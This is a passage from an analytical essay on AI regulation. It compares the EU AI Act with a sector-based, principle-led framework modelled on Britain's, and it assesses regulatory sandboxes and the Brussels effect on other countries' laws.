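A company that moved to London would still have to comply with the Act if it kept selling to customers in the EU, as the Commission argued in 2021. A London startup that offers CV-sorting software to employers in Paris has the same duties as a startup in Berlin. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026), writing for ITIF, argues that the Act disproportionately burdens American companies because they supply most of the AI used in Europe. But five years earlier, ITIF's CDI had warned that the Act would help foreign competitors take market share from European firms.

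Still, startups often find their first customers close to home. If founders can test and sell a product in the United States without these requirements, they may prefer to start there and enter the EU later. This would be a loss for Europe even if no existing company moved.

In October 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business for Europe, the Middle East and Africa warned of a startup exodus. Yasmin and Sophia (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI*, that regulation, a lack of funding and skills shortages were leading startups to consider relocating. But these startups may not move, and Amazon has its own interest in lighter EU rules.

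Startups were already leaving Europe before the Act. In 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported on startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that had reached valuations of over $1 billion. Close to 30% of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The Act cannot have caused most of these moves, since the Commission only proposed it in April 2021.

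Access to capital is probably a bigger reason. Fast-growing companies can raise large sums more easily in the United States, while most business owners in Europe still fund growth from their own profits, according to data from the accounting firm EY reported in *AI Is Everywhere, Investor Money Isn't* (Stanislavova, 2026). The owners were also cautious about costs, regulation and uncertainty. The AI Act may not even be the most expensive of the EU's digital rules. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that companies spend €60.2 billion a year complying with cybersecurity rules, about 18 times its figure for the AI Act.

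## What does Nabil propose instead, and should other countries copy the EU?

In the March 2025 submission, Nabil asks the US Congress for a law that sets out common principles for AI and lets existing regulators decide what those principles mean for hiring, medicine or banking. This is close to the plan in the British government's 2023 white paper. He prefers it to the EU's approach mainly because American and English law work in similar ways.

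### The argument from legal tradition

Most of continental Europe has civil law, in which legislators try to settle the details in written codes. England and the United States have common law, in which judges build up the law case by case and statutes often leave more open. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, Nabil (2024) describes the EU's long negotiation over detailed AI rules as typical of civil law. He argues that in a common-law country, regulators and courts would answer many of the same questions later.

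Nabil uses this to answer Americans who say their country is falling behind because it lacks a comprehensive AI law like the EU's. He replies that passing a law does not make a country a leader in AI, and that different legal systems need statutes at different times. In the 2023 letter to the White House, he adds that technology-neutral sector laws could also cover later inventions, such as quantum computing, without a new statute for each one.

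The argument explains the AI Act's form, but it is a weaker reason for Americans to avoid a similar law. Common-law countries also write long, detailed statutes, such as Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Ireland has common law and applies the AI Act. The AI Act also leaves a lot to guidelines, technical standards and delegated acts.

The United States also differs from Britain in relevant ways. American states can pass their own AI laws, and several have. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A law based on broad principles would be unclear in many places, so companies could more easily challenge regulators' interpretations unless Congress expressly authorized agencies to fill in the details. Nabil does not discuss the ruling in his 2025 submission.

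### The framework Nabil wants

Britain's white paper has five principles: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Nabil suggests that Congress put similar principles into law and divide the work as follows:

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Congress and the federal government | Set the principles, decide which risks to tolerate and update the law when new risks appear |
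| Sector regulators | Write guidance for their sectors, enforce it and adjust it with experience |
| A central risk body of scientists, officials and independent business representatives | Look for new risks, advise the government whether to act and recommend a regulator for the job |
| Businesses | Follow the guidance and tell regulators when a safeguard fails |

The CV-sorting tool would have no fixed risk label under this system. Employment regulators would decide what its maker had to do, and they could ask less of a tool that only removes duplicate applications than of one that ranks people. The rules would fit the product better, but the maker might have to wait longer to learn what they were.

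Nabil also wants regulators to have a statutory duty to consider innovation, so that they weigh the harm of slowing a technology down as well as the technology's risks. In his 2023 reply to the British government, he went further and proposed innovation as a sixth core principle. A duty to consider innovation could stop a regulator from ignoring the benefits of a cheap language exam, but it could also give companies another argument against rules they oppose.

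Nabil also thinks it is harmful for the US to have no federal framework. In October 2025, he described the result as "at once burdensome and inadequate" because companies face duplicate paperwork from states and federal agencies, while areas such as data privacy still lack proper safeguards. He doesn't fit easily among opponents of AI regulation, since he objects to both the EU's law and the lack of a federal one in the US.

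Nabil admits that regulators may apply the same principles unevenly. For example, an AI investment adviser that handles personal data could fall under the Federal Trade Commission, two banking and consumer finance agencies, and state regulators. The central body would look for inconsistencies, and in the British consultation he suggested empowering a body to review contradictory guidance. But giving that body more power would make the system more like the horizontal regulation he wants to avoid.

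In his October 2025 submission, Nabil complains that American agencies rely too much on informal guidance, which has no binding force and can change without notice. But the British framework he recommends as a starting point also works largely through guidance. He proposes giving its principles a statutory basis, which Britain has not done.

### How the British model has fared

Five legal scholars at the University of Bristol, including Andrew Charlesworth and Albert Sanchez-Graells, sent the British government a very critical reply two days before Nabil sent his mostly favourable one. Sanchez-Graells summarises their objections in *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*. They said that the government had not mapped which regulators had which powers, so nobody could tell whether existing laws covered the risks. They expected gaps, especially in policing.

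They also thought the principles were too vague to enforce and that regulators lacked the digital skills to enforce them. In their view, the "innovation first" approach would put the public interest second and threaten regulators' independence. Nabil's proposed innovation duty would probably increase the threat to their independence.

Nabil partly accepted the other points. He strongly supported the white paper's proposals for a shared team of AI experts and a legal duty on regulators to take the principles into account. By October 2025, he was saying that many American regulators also lacked in-house expertise. A context-specific approach needs skilled staff in every sector, so a shortage of expertise affects it at least as much as it does the AI Act.

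In February 2024, the British government promised regulators £10 million to build their AI skills. It did not create the legal duty, and Britain still has no dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) describes a system that relies on laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, employment and product safety. A government spokesperson told the magazine that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient".

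Recent debate in Britain has mostly been about the most advanced AI models. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the government was struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover. The same month, the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

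By December, the government was putting an international agreement ahead of a British law. It hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree on common safeguards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds then defended sector-based oversight and rejected mandatory outside testing of models before release. He fears that stricter rules would make it harder for Britain to get the best American systems, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

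Nabil's proposal leaves a gap for general-purpose models, which can create risks in many sectors at once and have no sector regulator clearly responsible for them. His central body could spot such a risk but would then have to find a regulator to deal with it, whereas the EU has the AI Office for this.

In 2023, Nabil dismissed threats from superintelligent AI as "overhyped" and "at least several decades away". He left that passage out of the otherwise very similar March 2025 submission. The forecast already looks far too confident, and a framework designed around it would need more than a central advisory body.

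None of this shows that the EU's model works better for ordinary uses such as hiring. The EU's rules for high-risk AI have not taken effect, and Britain's principles have no legal force of their own, so there is little to compare yet.

### Sandboxes as a way to correct the rules

Nabil proposes dealing with uncertainty about future risks by testing rules on a small scale, in regulatory sandboxes. A company tries out its product while the regulator watches how the existing rules affect it. If a rule proves pointless or too weak, the regulator can change it for everyone. Nabil thinks sandboxes would also give the EU a "tool for course correction" if parts of the AI Act prove to be mistakes.

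Nabil cares most about the last step, changing the rule for everyone. If only the companies in the sandbox escape a bad rule, they gain an unfair advantage over competitors, a problem known as regulatory privilege. He therefore wants waivers to be short and tied to a specific fault in the rules. He also wants open selection criteria and regular reviews of the results. He recommends a mix of general and sector-specific sandboxes, because a general one may never see enough medical or educational products for regulators to learn much about either.

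Nabil holds American proposals to the same standards. *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2025) criticises the SANDBOX Act, a US Senate bill that would let the White House waive almost any federal rule for up to twelve years. Nabil suggests one to two years instead. He also objects that the bill treats sandboxes mainly as a way to create jobs and growth, when their purpose should be to produce evidence for better rules.

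### Was Nabil right about the EU's sandboxes?

Nabil made four objections to the EU's plan in an October 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Reforming the European Union’s Proposed AI Regulatory Sandbox*. The final law appeared a few months later, and in the 2024 article he called its version of sandboxes "a step in the right direction".

| Objection in October 2023 | Position under the final law |
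|---|---|
| Companies get no relief from the rules, so they have little reason to join | Companies that follow the sandbox plan and official guidance are safe from fines under the Act |
| Innovation is a low priority, and the EU has no good way to learn from the results | Innovation and regulatory learning are explicit aims, and national authorities must report every year |
| Sandboxes are general and not sector-specific | Member states need only one sandbox, but can add others for particular sectors |
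| Some proposals would keep out foreign companies, such as a ban on sending sandbox data abroad | Entry rules are fairly open, and Spain's sandbox accepts companies based elsewhere |

Nabil still wrote in 2024 that the EU's sandbox "appears to provide no such relief". He cites Article 57 for this but does not discuss its twelfth paragraph, which protects a company from fines if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the test. The company remains liable for any harm to third parties.

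So the claim was right about the 2021 draft, which had no such protection, but it is too strong for the final law. Nabil defines relief as an exemption from certain rules or a faster registration process. Article 57(12) gives no exemption, since the company must still work towards meeting every requirement. But fear of a fine is a main reason a small company might avoid an uncertain area of law, and the Act removes that fear during the test. Authorities must also take a company's sandbox results into account to speed up its conformity assessment, which is close to the faster registration Nabil describes.

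Companies also probably don't need waivers to take part in a sandbox. Nabil blames the lack of waivers for weak interest in Spain's sandbox, but he reports that ten projects had successfully taken part in Norway's, where the regulator gives advice on EU data protection rules that it has no power to waive. France's data protection authority likewise offers help with compliance but no exemptions.

Timing may be a bigger problem. Spain announced the first EU sandbox in June 2022, but many countries moved more slowly. The Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, the date Nabil gives. The Digital Omnibus moved that deadline to 2 August 2027, four months before the rules for Annex III uses begin. Tests in Norway take three to six months, so a company that joins a sandbox opened on the deadline could still be testing when the rules start to apply.

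Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University whose work Nabil often cites, is sceptical of sandboxes in general and argues that a decade of experience has produced little evidence of benefit. Nabil cites figures from the British government, which says that its financial sandbox, the world's first, advised more than 800 companies and cut their time to market by about 40%. These figures are weak evidence against her view, because they suggest a benefit for the companies but not necessarily for consumers or for the quality of the rules.

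The American record is worse. At least eleven states had created financial or similar sandboxes, but Nabil acknowledges that only three of the state financial sandboxes had admitted anyone by November 2021. Utah's sandbox for legal services did better, with 31 participants. Nabil concludes that the design of sandboxes matters more than their number, and he warns that participant numbers do not prove success. The better test is how many rules regulators have improved because of a sandbox, but he offers much less evidence on that.

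### Is the world copying the AI Act?

Nabil addresses his warning to legislators who might copy the Act. Other American critics worry about the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a hearing that this effect and state laws could squeeze American AI companies from both sides, according to the institute's *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*. Nabil does not use the term "Brussels effect" in the 2021 article or in his submissions to the British and American governments.

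*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto Brussels effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt laws similar to the EU's. Congress could follow all of Nabil's advice and still prevent only the de jure effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung studied the 2021 draft and tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the Act. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution expected a more limited effect. He thought international online platforms and makers of regulated products would often follow the EU's rules worldwide, but companies building software for a single client or country mostly would not.

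There is only limited evidence of a de facto effect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, with the largest group in the US. But a company can mention a law without complying with it, and American companies that sell AI in Europe have to comply there anyway. The Brussels effect occurs only if they also apply the rules at home. The article itself notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services.

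Governments have copied the Act selectively. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also puts special duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, far below the EU's maximum for breaking its high-risk rules. Japan, whose light-touch approach Nabil has praised, passed an AI law in 2025 with no fines. Bradford (2025), the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", lists Australia, Brazil, Canada and India among the countries working on AI laws, though such plans often change or fail.

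In the United States, Colorado came closest to the EU's approach with a 2024 law on high-risk AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state's legislators voted in August 2025 to postpone the law before it took effect, much as the EU later did with its own high-risk rules.

More recent state laws take a different approach. California requires transparency from developers of the most advanced models, New York requires them to report incidents, and Illinois requires independent safety audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* concludes that together these laws are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. But they resemble the Act's rules for general-purpose models, not the list of high-risk uses that Nabil criticises. The United States has so far largely avoided copying that list, as he advised, but it has not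 adopted the federal framework he prefers.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (2023), Nabil suggests that the UN could help developing countries set up a risk assessment framework like the British one. He advises emerging-market countries designing AI sandboxes to borrow suitable parts from several programmes instead of copying any one country's. Borrowing selectively seems sensible for AI laws too, even for governments that reject his argument from legal tradition. A country that copied the EU's high-risk rules today would be adopting untested requirements, and it might lack the regulators or technical standards to make them work. The British framework takes fewer resources to copy, but it also depends on regulators with enough staff and expertise, which many poorer countries do not have.
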